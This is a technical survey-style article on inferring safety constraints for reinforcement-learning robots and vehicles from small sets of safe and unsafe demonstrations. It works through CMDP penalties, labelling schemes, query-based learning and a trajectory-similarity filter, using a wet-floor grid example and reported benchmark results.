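# Learning Safety Constraints from a Few Safe and Unsafe Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning

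## What is learned, and what "task-agnostic" means

Learning safety constraints from demonstrations is a branch of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward describes a job, such as reaching a shelf or walking forwards, and usually leaves out most of what the program must not do on the way. An engineer supplies recordings of safe runs, and sometimes unsafe ones, and an algorithm infers a rule from them, so the engineer doesn't have to write the prohibitions by hand. Researchers hope that programs with other jobs can then obey the same rule. Most of the examples come from robotics and automated driving.

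### Rewards, costs and a wet floor

At each step $t$, the program, called an agent, is in a state $s_t$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the dynamics of the environment determine the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory given to a learning algorithm as an example. A task is one reward function in a given environment.

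A robot moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, on a floor of 5 by 5 cells, numbered by column and row from (1,1) in the bottom left corner. Every step earns a reward of −1 and the run ends at the goal, so the best policy is to take a shortest route. There is water on the middle cell, (3,3). Driving into it is unsafe, but the reward doesn't penalize it. Tasks on this floor differ only in their start and goal. In the crossing task, from (1,3) to (5,3), the straight line takes four steps and runs through the water, while the shortest dry route takes six. In the corner task, from (1,1) to (5,5), there are 70 shortest routes of eight steps each, and 34 of them avoid the water.

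The standard way to add a prohibition to such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It has a second function, the cost $c(s,a)$, with higher numbers for less safe behaviour, and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

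The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In the floor example, it can be 1. The safety cost there is 1 for a move into (3,3) and 0 for any other move. The penalty of one unit per step is part of the reward and is separate from this safety cost.

With $d = 0$, the agent may never enter the spill. A positive limit is weaker because it applies to an average over runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can then enter even a very costly state if the chance of reaching it is small. At $d = 0.5$, the best policy for the crossing task drives through the spill in half of its runs and averages five steps. For this reason, Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, limit the cost of each single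 step. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit of zero in their theory but a very small positive one in their experiments, because their neural network never outputs a cost of exactly zero and so no policy could have met a limit of zero.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Most algorithms do not solve the constrained problem directly. They turn the cost into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

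$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]-d\Big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. A simple version of the training loop appears in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), by Kim, Swamy and colleagues. The algorithm trains a policy on $r - \lambda_i c$, measures that policy's expected total cost $C_i$, and sets

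$$\lambda_{i+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(C_i-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

In the crossing task with $d = 0$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the weight $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the agent drives straight through. The weight rises to 0.8 and then to 1.6. At 1.6, the wet route is worth −5.6 and the dry one −6, so the agent still takes the wet route. At 2.4, the wet route is worth −6.4, so the agent goes round, its cost is zero, and the weight stops changing. In real training, the plain update tends to make the weight oscillate and lets the agent violate the constraint along the way. Kim and colleagues used a variant with added damping.

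The crossing task needs a weight above 2 because the detour takes two extra steps. In the corner task, any weight above zero is enough because the dry routes are no longer than the wet ones. The cost function is the same in both tasks, but the weight needed to enforce it depends on how much reward the agent gives up by complying. This dependence affects whether a learned rule can transfer to another task.

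### Why the cost function is hard to write

Everything so far takes $c$ as given. In the floor example, it marks one cell. Kim and colleagues use the example of a household robot in a kitchen, which should not break a plate whether its owner has asked it to make a sandwich or clear the table. An engineer can write down a limit on the torque in the robot's joints, but "do not break the plates" is harder to put into mathematics because it depends on grip, contact and how the plates are stacked. It is also easy to leave out, because a human helper would understand it without being told and so the owner never thinks to say it.

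Other prohibitions are easy to remember but hard to state. An off-road vehicle must avoid ground that would flip it over, but nobody has a ready formula for such ground. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the safe gap between cars merging on a motorway shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. The task itself is often much easier to specify. Anwar and colleagues divide an instruction into "do this", which a short reward function can usually express, and "do not do that", which they propose to learn. Zhang, Chou and Chiu still give the difficulty of stating constraints as the reason for learning them from demonstrations in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026).

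Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens still requires a function that recognises the bad thing. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint than a penalty to weigh against arriving sooner.

### Three claims under one word

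Authors call their work "task-agnostic" in at least three senses, and the differences matter for what an experiment can show.

In the weakest sense, "task-agnostic" means that the procedure runs on any task without a cost function written for that task. Correia and Alexandre (2023) use the word this way in *DEFENDER* for a filter that stops runs resembling unsafe demonstrations. They report no test in which demonstrations from one task protect an agent on another. A procedure that is task-agnostic in this sense need not produce anything reusable. In the floor example, it could require new recordings for every new pair of start and goal.

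A stronger claim is that the learned constraint should stay correct when the reward changes. The rule "keep out of (3,3)" meets this standard on the floor because the water is there whatever the errand. Jang and colleagues use "task-agnostic" in this sense. They split what a demonstrator appears to want into a task reward and a task-agnostic remainder, then combine the remainder with a new task reward.

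The most demanding claim is that the constraint also holds when the dynamics change, for instance on a different robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It proves that an idealised version of constraint learning from safe runs recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable. This set is larger than the set of states in which failure has already happened, and it depends on the robot. Suppose the demonstrator on the floor is a heavy robot that needs an extra cell to stop. Once it reaches (2,3) heading right, it will end up in the water. Its safe runs never contain that state, so the learned rule forbids it as well as the water. A lighter robot could stop or turn at (2,3), so for that robot the rule is stricter than necessary. Conversely, a rule learned from the lighter robot forbids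 only the water. If the heavy robot's controller checks that rule just one step ahead, it will detect the danger too late to stop.

A constraint can therefore be right for every task one robot receives and still be wrong for another robot. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested new goals and changed dynamics separately, on 10 by 10 grids where constraints limited how often an agent could visit certain cells. One of the methods compared stored the demonstrators' policies and, for each new reward, picked the one that scored best. This method stayed safe when it was given new goals on the same grid. It broke the constraints when it used policies from grids where a fifth of the actions were random on grids where none were.

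Success on another robot doesn't show that a constraint will work for another goal either. For example, an algorithm might learn from one crossing of the floor along row 4 and forbid every cell the demonstrator did not enter. A second robot with different motors could repeat that crossing under the rule, but a robot sent from (1,1) to (5,1) would start on a forbidden cell. Kim and colleagues regard this over-conservatism as the typical failure of learning from a single task, and their remedy is to learn from several tasks at once.

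Many experiments change more than one thing at once. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, and transferred it to a Point robot with a different body and a different reward, and also to an Ant with two disabled legs. Agents using the learned constraint reached expert level in both cases. This is real evidence of transfer, but the constraint forbade a region of space, which is about the easiest kind of constraint to transfer between bodies. For the Point robot, they also retrained the constraint on position alone, because the rest of the Ant's state didn't apply to the Point robot.

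### How this differs from imitation

Demonstrations can also teach an agent what to do. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a function from states to the actions the demonstrator took in them. One crossing along row 4 demonstrates actions for six cells of the floor, so a robot starting at (1,1) has no action to copy. Liu and colleagues add that small prediction errors can cascade, since each one carries the agent further from the recorded states. Constraint learning aims to learn only what is prohibited, leaving the agent to work out its route from the new reward.

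Both approaches can learn from the same recordings. In the experiments of *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), an explicit constraint learner and an imitation-style learner both train on the same 40 human-driven runs per task. A comparison on the original task may show no difference between the approaches. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that added the task reward to a well-known imitation method. The baseline matched their method on the original Ant. After the transfer, it committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, which suggests that it had forbidden far too much.

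Lindner and colleagues saw a related failure in a driving simulator. The demonstrations showed cars turning left and right at a junction, and the test was to go straight. Copying the demonstrations did badly because none of them went straight. Their constraint learner drove safely and, with enough demonstrations, achieved a high return. When its optimiser found no acceptable policy, it defaulted to standing still before the junction.

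### How this differs from learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. It could in principle represent the prohibition as a learned penalty near the spill, but that penalty would have a fixed size. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstrator who takes a path worth 9 and refuses a shorter one worth 10. Either a penalty of 1.5 on the shorter path or a rule forbidding that path would explain the choice. If a new reward lowers the value of the permitted path to 8, the agent with the penalty takes the shorter path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while the agent with the rule still avoids it.

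The learned reward includes $\lambda c$, with $\lambda$ fixed at a value that suited the old task. A penalty of 0.5 on the spill accounts for any dry run in the corner task but fails in the crossing task. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with the same constraint, there may be no single penalty that makes both demonstrators' behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method, which rescales the learned cost for each task.

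Lindner and colleagues give a second proof for positive limits. At $d = 0.5$, the best policy for the crossing task has to mix the wet and dry routes. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must value the two routes equally, so driving through the water every time is also optimal under that reward.

A learned penalty can still be useful. On this floor, any penalty above 2 protects every task, because going around one cell adds at most two steps. Liu and colleagues also cite Hugessen and colleagues' finding that folding the constraint into a learned reward makes training more stable. Recovering a reusable cost from that reward afterwards requires finding the right multiplier, which is as much work as solving the constrained problem. New dynamics are also a problem for learned rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)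 guarantees that a reward transfers to any dynamics if it is learned from at least two experts whose dynamics differ enough, but guarantees transfer only to local changes in dynamics if there is one expert.

Constraint learning, like reward learning, has the weakness that several answers can fit the same evidence. The single crossing along row 4 makes sense equally well if the water is at (3,3), at (2,3), at (4,3), or in all three cells.

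## Collecting and labelling the demonstrations

Two well-chosen recordings can show where the water is. Instead of following row 4 all the way, the robot can go right to (2,3), up, right twice, down to (4,3) and right to the goal, which also takes six steps. This safe run shows that (2,3) and (4,3) are dry. A second run goes straight along row 3 and is labelled unsafe, so at least one cell on that line is forbidden. The safe run entered every cell on the line except (3,3), so (3,3) must be water. Two runs are enough here because the rule concerns single cells, both labels are correct and the runs were chosen carefully, but real datasets rarely meet all three conditions.

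### Which runs to record

A dataset of safe runs is the least dangerous to collect. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* uses such a dataset, in which the learner sees the expert's runs and the rewards but no costs. A "safe" label means that the whole run obeyed the rule, but it doesn't show whether the places the run avoided were forbidden. To infer a prohibition, the learner has to assume that the demonstrator wanted the reward and would have taken a better route if the rule had allowed one. In the corner task, a dry route gives up no reward, so even a perfect demonstrator reveals little about the water. Learning from safe runs alone therefore requires a demonstrator who is good at the task, and usually an engineer who knows the reward.

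Runs labelled unsafe give more direct evidence, provided they are actually unsafe and otherwise competent. In their paper on *OSIL*, a method that learns from recordings alone, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) added low-reward runs to the unsafe set on two navigation tasks, and none of the algorithms they compared learned a safe policy. A robot can get a low reward by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a small set of bad examples cannot cover all of these behaviours.

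A third option is to mark a few unsafe runs and leave a larger collection unlabelled. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) used 50 unsafe runs and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Nobody has to certify any run as safe, because the method assumes only that the marked runs are less safe on average than the unlabelled ones. The size of that difference depends on the task. In the OSIL data for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the marked runs had a mean cost of 460 and the unlabelled ones 122. For a simulated swimmer the figures were 155 and 110, which leaves much less contrast to learn from. The unlabelled runs must also perform the task well, since the agent learns it by imitating them.

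### What a label asserts

In the straight, wet crossing, step-level labels would mark the second move, into (3,3), as unsafe and the other three as safe, but someone would have to judge all four. A trajectory-level label is a single label for the whole run. Here it would mark the run as unsafe, and the learner would have to work out where it went wrong. Burnwal and colleagues name surgical robotics and toxic chatbot replies as areas where labelling a run is easier than assigning a cost to each step. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) also uses run-level labels, because labelling single states takes a lot of work. The evaluator labels only runs unlike those already seen, and labelling stops when nothing new turns up.

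Cutting runs into segments reduces the compute needed for training but can make some labels wrong. The last two moves of the wet crossing are both onto dry cells, but a segment containing only those moves would still be labelled "unsafe" because the whole run was. SafeMIL leaves these errors in and averages over large batches of segments, where the segments that are actually unsafe should still raise the mean.

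Checkpoint labels avoid this problem. In *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), the labeller records at intervals whether the run has broken the rule yet. If the answer is no at step 20 and yes at step 40, the first violation happened between steps 21 and 40. This assumes that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation. A labeller who finds the interval containing the first violation therefore knows the label for every checkpoint in the run.

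Low and colleagues also define "unsafe" differently. In the floor example, a single entry into the water breaks the rule, but they count a run as unsafe when an unseen running total exceeds an unseen tolerance. Their example is a car leaving its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. A method that assumes every unsafe run contains a forbidden state would misinterpret such labels.

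Low and colleagues varied the spacing of the checkpoints on four simulated running and walking robots, with 1,000 labelled runs each. The learner was not given the limit on total cost, which was 25.

| Robot | Mean cost, label every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

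Sparser labels did not worsen the Ant's results, but they pushed the Walker2d over the limit. With 5,000 runs and a single label at the end of each, the Ant's mean cost stayed within the limit at 16.6, while the HalfCheetah's rose to 50.8.

A simulator produced all of these labels from a cost function that the researchers already had. Burnwal and colleagues similarly took their "unsafe" runs from the highest-cost 25 or 30 per cent of an existing dataset. Such labels are consistent and easy to produce, and they let researchers check the learned constraint against the known cost function. But these experiments don't show whether people can label demonstrations equally well for a rule that nobody has written down.

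Low and colleagues ran one small test with a human annotator, who watched 100 runs of the HalfCheetah robot for each of three training repeats and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. The resulting policies stayed upright in 67 per cent of test runs, which is better than the 50 and 33 per cent for two other methods but still far from reliable.

People also mislabel demonstrations. When Low and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the simulated labels at random, the Hopper's mean cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9, and at 20 per cent it reached 49.0. The Ant's cost stayed under the limit throughout. They describe their method as robust to moderate noise, which is fair for most of the tasks they tried but not for the Hopper. OSIL also got worse as the share of wrong labels grew. Random flips are probably a mild test, because a human annotator is likely to miss the same kind of violation repeatedly.

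### Where unsafe runs come from

Unsafe demonstrations can come from records of past violations. Burnwal and colleagues suggest vehicle crashes, drivers running red lights and chatbot replies that users have reported as toxic. Collecting these causes no new harm, but the records contain only the violations that somebody noticed, in the situations that people happened to meet. Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn to avoid a kind of behaviour that is missing from the data, and that the choice of examples can carry human biases into the rule. When they cut the unsafe set from 50 runs to 20, 10 and 5 on one navigation task, performance fell gradually, which they attribute to poorer coverage.

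The agent's own crashes during training are another source. In TraCeS, the agent practises, a labeller marks some of its runs, and the algorithm updates both its estimate of the rule and the policy. Early policies break the rule often, and Low and colleagues offer no guarantee against violations during training, so for most real machines this phase would have to take place in simulation. TraCeS also needs many labels. The main experiments used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, on top of an existing labelled dataset used to start the estimator. With a budget of 1,000 runs, the mean cost still stayed under the limit on all 12 tasks, though the reward was often lower. The algorithm requests labels for the runs whose estimated cost is least certain. When the researchers chose runs at random instead, two of the 12 tasks went over the limit.

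An engineer can also cause violations deliberately. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, wrote a controller that steers a simulated robot towards a random point for 15 steps and then straight at the centre of an obstacle. This is easy when the engineer knows where the obstacle is, but then the safety rule is not hard to write directly.

Finally, software can generate unsafe runs without anyone observing one. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random inputs and labels a run unsafe if it scores better on the task objective than the demonstrator's run, assuming that an optimal demonstrator would have chosen it if it were safe. The label is wrong if the run was safe and the demonstrator overlooked it.

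### How much a small set can support

A standard result from learning theory gives a sense of scale. Suppose there are $H$ candidate constraints, one of which is correct, and the learner keeps any candidate that agrees with the labels on all $m$ recorded runs. A bad candidate is one that misjudges more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. If the runs are independent, it agrees with all $m$ labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most $He^{-\varepsilon m}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

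$$m \ \ge\ \frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound gives 199 runs. With that many, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the learned constraint misjudges at most one run in twenty. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates. If any subset of the 25 floor cells could be wet, there are more than 33 million candidates, but 407 runs suffice. Greater accuracy has a larger effect. With 1,000 candidates, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the requirement to 991 runs. With 1,000 candidates and 50 runs, the formula allows errors on about a fifth of all runs, and with five runs it gives no guarantee.

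The bound gives a number of runs that is always enough under its assumptions, but a learner may succeed with fewer, as it did with the two chosen runs at the start of this section. The assumptions are demanding. The list of candidates must include the true rule, the labels must be right, and the runs must be independent, so fifty checkpoints from one run do not count as fifty runs. Neural networks have no finite list of candidates, so theorists replace $\ln H$ with a measure of how flexible the network is.

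The most serious problem appears when the agent acts on what it has learned. The bound covers new runs from the same source as the recordings, and a new policy is a different source. Suppose 5 per cent of the recorded runs on the floor went through the water. The rule "nothing is forbidden" misjudges only those runs, so it meets the target of one error in twenty. A robot that follows this rule on the crossing task drives through the water every time. Reward makes the problem worse, because an agent maximising it will seek out any shortcut the learned rule wrongly permits. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) notes that the usual guarantees for choosing which examples to label assume a fixed source of data, whereas an agent may behave differently in every episode. TraCeS addresses this by collecting labels on the agent's new runs and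 retraining its estimator as the policy changes.

### When too few demonstrations stop the agent altogether

Quessy and colleagues studied an agent that learns first from recordings and then by acting. Their simulated robots, which observed the scene as small images, had to reach a goal without touching a block or the walls of a narrow passage. The recordings included runs that reached the goal and runs that deliberately broke the constraint. The agent learned from these recordings to predict the effects of its actions, the chance of a violation and a "safe set" of states. It then planned a few steps ahead, accepting only plans likely to avoid a violation and end inside the safe set.

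The results were close to all or nothing. On the simplest task, steering around a block by setting the velocity, the agent never earned any reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In the narrow passage, the threshold was 50. On a third task, where the robot controlled its acceleration and could not observe its speed, none of the numbers of demonstrations tested gave a reliable policy.

The problem is that the labels treat failing at the task as being in danger. A state belongs to the safe set if it appears in a successful run or leads towards such states, and a run succeeds only if it reaches the goal. An agent with few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal. Its failed episodes join the training data, the states in them look less safe, and the safe set shrinks. The agent then explores less and fails more. After 50 updates on the simplest task, the safe set had almost disappeared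 and the agent stayed where it started, so it avoided danger but could not complete the task.

Quessy and colleagues propose a remedy called "optimistic forgetting". If the agent's return over the last 25 episodes falls below a set minimum, the algorithm deletes those episodes from its data. With this change, the agent learned the simplest task from 25 demonstrations and reached the goal on the acceleration task from 125. The method needs some successful demonstrations to fall back on. Because it selects episodes by return alone, it can delete those that ended in a collision along with those in which the agent merely got lost. The published learning curves track return and do not show whether collisions became more common.

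The same study also tried to generate demonstrations without the hand-written controller. An agent practised for 4 million steps with a reward for visiting varied states and developing four distinguishable skills. The researchers took the good runs from a skill that reached the goal, and collected runs that hit the block by starting the agent at random positions. The practice reward also included the distance to the goal, a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for violations, although the researchers call the method unsupervised. Without the bonus and the penalty, the agent got stuck on the block. Sorting the runs also required a signal for each violation, so the procedure needs a working violation detector before it can start learning the constraint.

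With 200 demonstrations from each source, half of them violations, the agent learned more slowly from the self-generated runs than from the controller's, partly because the skills reached the goal but did not stop there. After 50 more episodes, however, the self-generated runs led to a larger safe set, which Quessy and colleagues attribute to their greater variety. On the acceleration task, the practice did not produce any useful goal-reaching runs in a reasonable time.

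### Asking one question at a time

An agent can ask for labels on the cases it is unsure of, instead of relying on a fixed set of labelled recordings. In SABRE, an algorithm designed by Bennett and colleagues, the agent may ask between episodes whether a particular action is safe in a state it has already visited, and the answer is yes or no. People find such answers easier to give than numbers, but each answer carries less information. A number can show how far a case is from being unsafe, whereas two "yes" answers reveal little about the cases beyond them.

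SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and one policy that is known to be safe, such as standing still or handing control to an expert. It proceeds as follows:

1. Discard every candidate that contradicts an answer so far, and allow only policies that all remaining candidates call safe, plus the known safe one.
2. Within the allowed policies, train the agent to reach states where the remaining candidates disagree.
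3. Run the resulting policy, and ask about the disputed actions in the states it visits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with the same allowed policies, then return to step 1. At the end, train on the real reward within the final set of allowed policies.

Suppose the engineer knows that exactly one cell of the floor is wet, and the robot starts at (1,3), where standing still is safe. The robot asks about moving up, down and right, and all three answers are "safe". It can now drive to (2,3), where it asks about the same three moves and learns that moving right is unsafe. After these six questions, only one candidate remains, and the robot has never touched the water.

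If the true rule is among the candidates and the known safe policy really is safe, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With high probability, the final policy also earns nearly as much as the best safe policy. This reward guarantee requires an underlying learning algorithm that can optimise any reward it receives, and limits on how complicated the environment and the candidate rules are. For episodes of $T$ steps and a tolerated loss of reward $\varepsilon$, the number of questions SABRE asks grows roughly as $T^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $T^4/\varepsilon$. A simpler agent that pursued the reward and asked whenever it reached a doubtful state would have no such limit on its questions.

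Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with five-step episodes. Over 7,000 episodes it reached a near-optimal return, took no unsafe actions and queried roughly 0.2 per cent of the state–action pairs it met. A standard algorithm without safety limits reached a similar return after taking many unsafe actions. The candidates were linear rules over features that the researchers supplied, so the test did not cover cases where the list of candidates is wrong. Bennett and colleagues call SABRE's dependence on a correct list a major limitation. If the robot's floor had a second puddle at (4,2), the six answers would be the same. The robot would conclude that every cell except (3,3) was dry, and could drive into the second puddle without asking.

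## Stopping runs that resemble unsafe demonstrations

An agent can use safe and unsafe demonstrations without inferring a rule from them. It can compare its current run with both sets and stop the run if it more closely matches the unsafe set. Correia and Alexandre's DEFENDER filter does this during training, without a list of candidate rules or a person to answer questions. The unsafe demonstrations must end in an unsafe state. The safe ones only have to avoid such states and don't have to perform the task well.

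### One step of DEFENDER

At every step of training, DEFENDER proceeds as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm adds the current state to its record of the run. In one version it adds the proposed action as well.
3. It measures the distance from the run so far to every demonstration, and combines the distances into one number for the safe set and one for the unsafe set.
4. If the safe number is smaller, the robot carries out the action and training continues as usual.
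5. Otherwise the episode ends before the robot acts. The agent receives the lowest reward the task can give, and a small neural network, trained on earlier steps, predicts the state that would have come next.

The distances come from dynamic time warping, a method for comparing sequences that may differ in speed or length. It matches each point of one sequence with one or more points of the other, keeping both in order, and adds up the differences between matched points. It chooses the matching with the smallest total. Correia (2025), in *Improving the Robustness of Demonstration Learning*, sets out the calculation as a table. For sequences $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $y_1,\dots,y_M$, each entry is

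$$D_{i,j}=|x_i-y_j|+\min\big(D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i-1,j-1},\ D_{i,j-1}\big),$$

where $D_{0,0}=0$ and every other entry in row 0 or column 0 is infinite. The last entry, $D_{N,M}$, is the cost of the alignment.

Suppose the state of a hopping robot is just the height of its body, and its current run is 1.0, 0.8, 0.5. There is one safe demonstration, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, and one unsafe demonstration, 1.0, 0.7, 0.4. The two tables, side by side, are:

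| Current run | Safe: 1.0 | Safe: 1.0 | Safe: 0.9 | Unsafe: 1.0 | Unsafe: 0.7 | Unsafe: 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The final entry for the safe run is the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.4, plus the smallest neighbouring entry, 0.1. The run's distance is therefore 0.5 from the safe demonstration and 0.2 from the unsafe one, so the episode stops. In the same columns, the distances from the safe and unsafe demonstrations are 0.1 and 0.9 after one step, and 0.1 and 0.5 after two, so the episode continued until the robot's height reached 0.5.

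A slower fall, such as 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, has zero warping distance from the unsafe demonstration, because warping can match repeated heights to the same point. This helps the filter recognise falls at different speeds, but it is a drawback when speed itself is the danger. A car that creeps up to a wall and one that races towards it pass through the same positions, so the filter can tell them apart only if the state includes velocity.

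When the record contains only states, the proposed action has no effect on the comparison. The robot at height 0.5 has to stop even if it proposes a push that would have saved it. The learning algorithm still assigns the low reward to that action. Over many episodes, the low value spreads back to the earlier actions that led to this state, and the agent learns to avoid that state.

### What the agent learns from a stop

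Giving the agent the lowest reward when a run is stopped discourages it only if continuing would have earned more. The three tasks in Correia and Alexandre's experiments reward the robot for every step it stays up, so stopping early loses reward. On the wet floor, however, every step earns −1, which is also the lowest reward. A robot stopped on its second step finishes with −2, while the dry crossing earns −6. An agent maximising reward would therefore learn to get stopped as soon as possible. To prevent this, someone who knew the task would have to choose a larger penalty.

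The purpose of the predicted next state is also unclear. The type of learning algorithm used here estimates an action's value from its reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In the standard update, which Correia also gives, the next state has zero weight once an episode has ended, so the prediction can matter only if the learner does not treat the stop as an ending. The published pseudocode marks the episode as finished but does not store the mark, so it does not show whether the learner treats the stop that way.

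### Choosing among 576 filters

Comparing a run with whole demonstrations can go wrong at the start of the run. In the floor crossing from the previous section, the safe demonstration detours through (2,4) and (4,4), while the unsafe one goes straight and ends in the water at (3,3). A robot waiting at (1,3) has recorded only that cell. If distance is the number of moves between cells, the distances from that cell add up to 17 for the safe demonstration and 3 for the unsafe one, so DEFENDER would stop the robot before it moved.

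The problem arises partly because the safe run is longer and has more differences to add up. *SAFECAST* (2026) divides each dynamic time warping cost by the number of matched pairs, though it uses the method for a different purpose, to discard near-duplicate robot runs from a failure detector's training data. Dividing the costs this way on the floor would give about 2.4 and 1, and the robot would still be stuck, because a failed run ends near where it began and so resembles the opening of almost any run.

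Correia and Alexandre tried eight ways of trimming the sequences. In two of them, they kept either the complete demonstration or only as many of its last steps as the current run has. In the other six, they applied a fixed window of 5 or 10 steps to the run, the demonstration, or both. For each set of demonstrations, they then took the smallest, average or largest distance. This gives 24 methods, and 576 combinations because the safe and unsafe sets can use different methods. For example, "MeanDemoW5 with MeanDemoW10" compares the average distance to safe demonstrations cut to 5 steps with the average distance to unsafe demonstrations cut to 10.

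To choose among them, the researchers trained an agent without a filter on all three tasks, saved its episodes and ran every filter on them. A filter's score was the average share of an episode that it allowed to run, multiplied by the share of episodes that were safe with the filter in place. If 64 per cent of the saved episodes ended in a crash, a filter that never intervened would score 0.36. One that stopped every episode halfway and prevented every crash would score 0.5. The researchers kept the five best filters for records of states and the five best for records of states and actions.

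A replay cannot show how a filter changes what the agent later learns. One of the ten winners, a state-action filter, stopped runs so early that agents learned nothing on any of the three tasks. They earned rewards of 1, 8 and −4, compared with 3,474, 9,359 and 3,326 for an unfiltered agent.

### Fewer crashes on two tasks out of three

The main experiments used 50 safe and 50 unsafe demonstrations per task and two standard learning algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages some randomness in the policy, and TD3, which keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower. The tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker2d has two legs, and the double pendulum is a jointed pole that a moving cart has to balance. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random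 seeds. With SAC and records of states, four of the filters gave these results:

| Filter (safe set, unsafe set) | Hopper crashes | Hopper reward | Pendulum crashes | Pendulum reward | Walker2d crashes | Walker2d reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 3,474 | 14% | 9,359 | 40% | 3,326 |
| MeanDemoW5, MeanDemoW10 | 11% | 3,600 | 22% | 9,357 | 13% | 4,281 |
| MeanBothW5, MeanBothW5 | 9% | 3,557 | 21% | 9,357 | 8% | 4,178 |
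| MinDemoW5, MinDemoW10 | 3% | 50 | 1% | 9,357 | 3% | 4,149 |
| MinDemoW10, MinDemoW10 | 0% | 1 | 1% | 9,356 | 3% | 3,998 |

The filters that average over demonstrations made both walking tasks much safer without reducing the reward. The effect on Hopper was even larger with TD3, where MeanDemoW5 with MeanDemoW10 cut crashes from 93 to 15 per cent. But if the rates cover all 5,000 training episodes, even 11 per cent means about 550 crashes. The figures count only the runs that reached an unsafe state. Correia and Alexandre do not report how many runs the filter stopped or how many of those would have ended well, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

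On the double pendulum, the same three averaging filters raised the crash rate with both learning algorithms. For a fixed policy, stopping some runs early can only reduce the number of crashes, so the increase must come from what the agents learned while training with the filters, or from chance. Chance is unlikely because the crash rate rose with every combination of filter and algorithm. Correia and Alexandre do not explain the increase.

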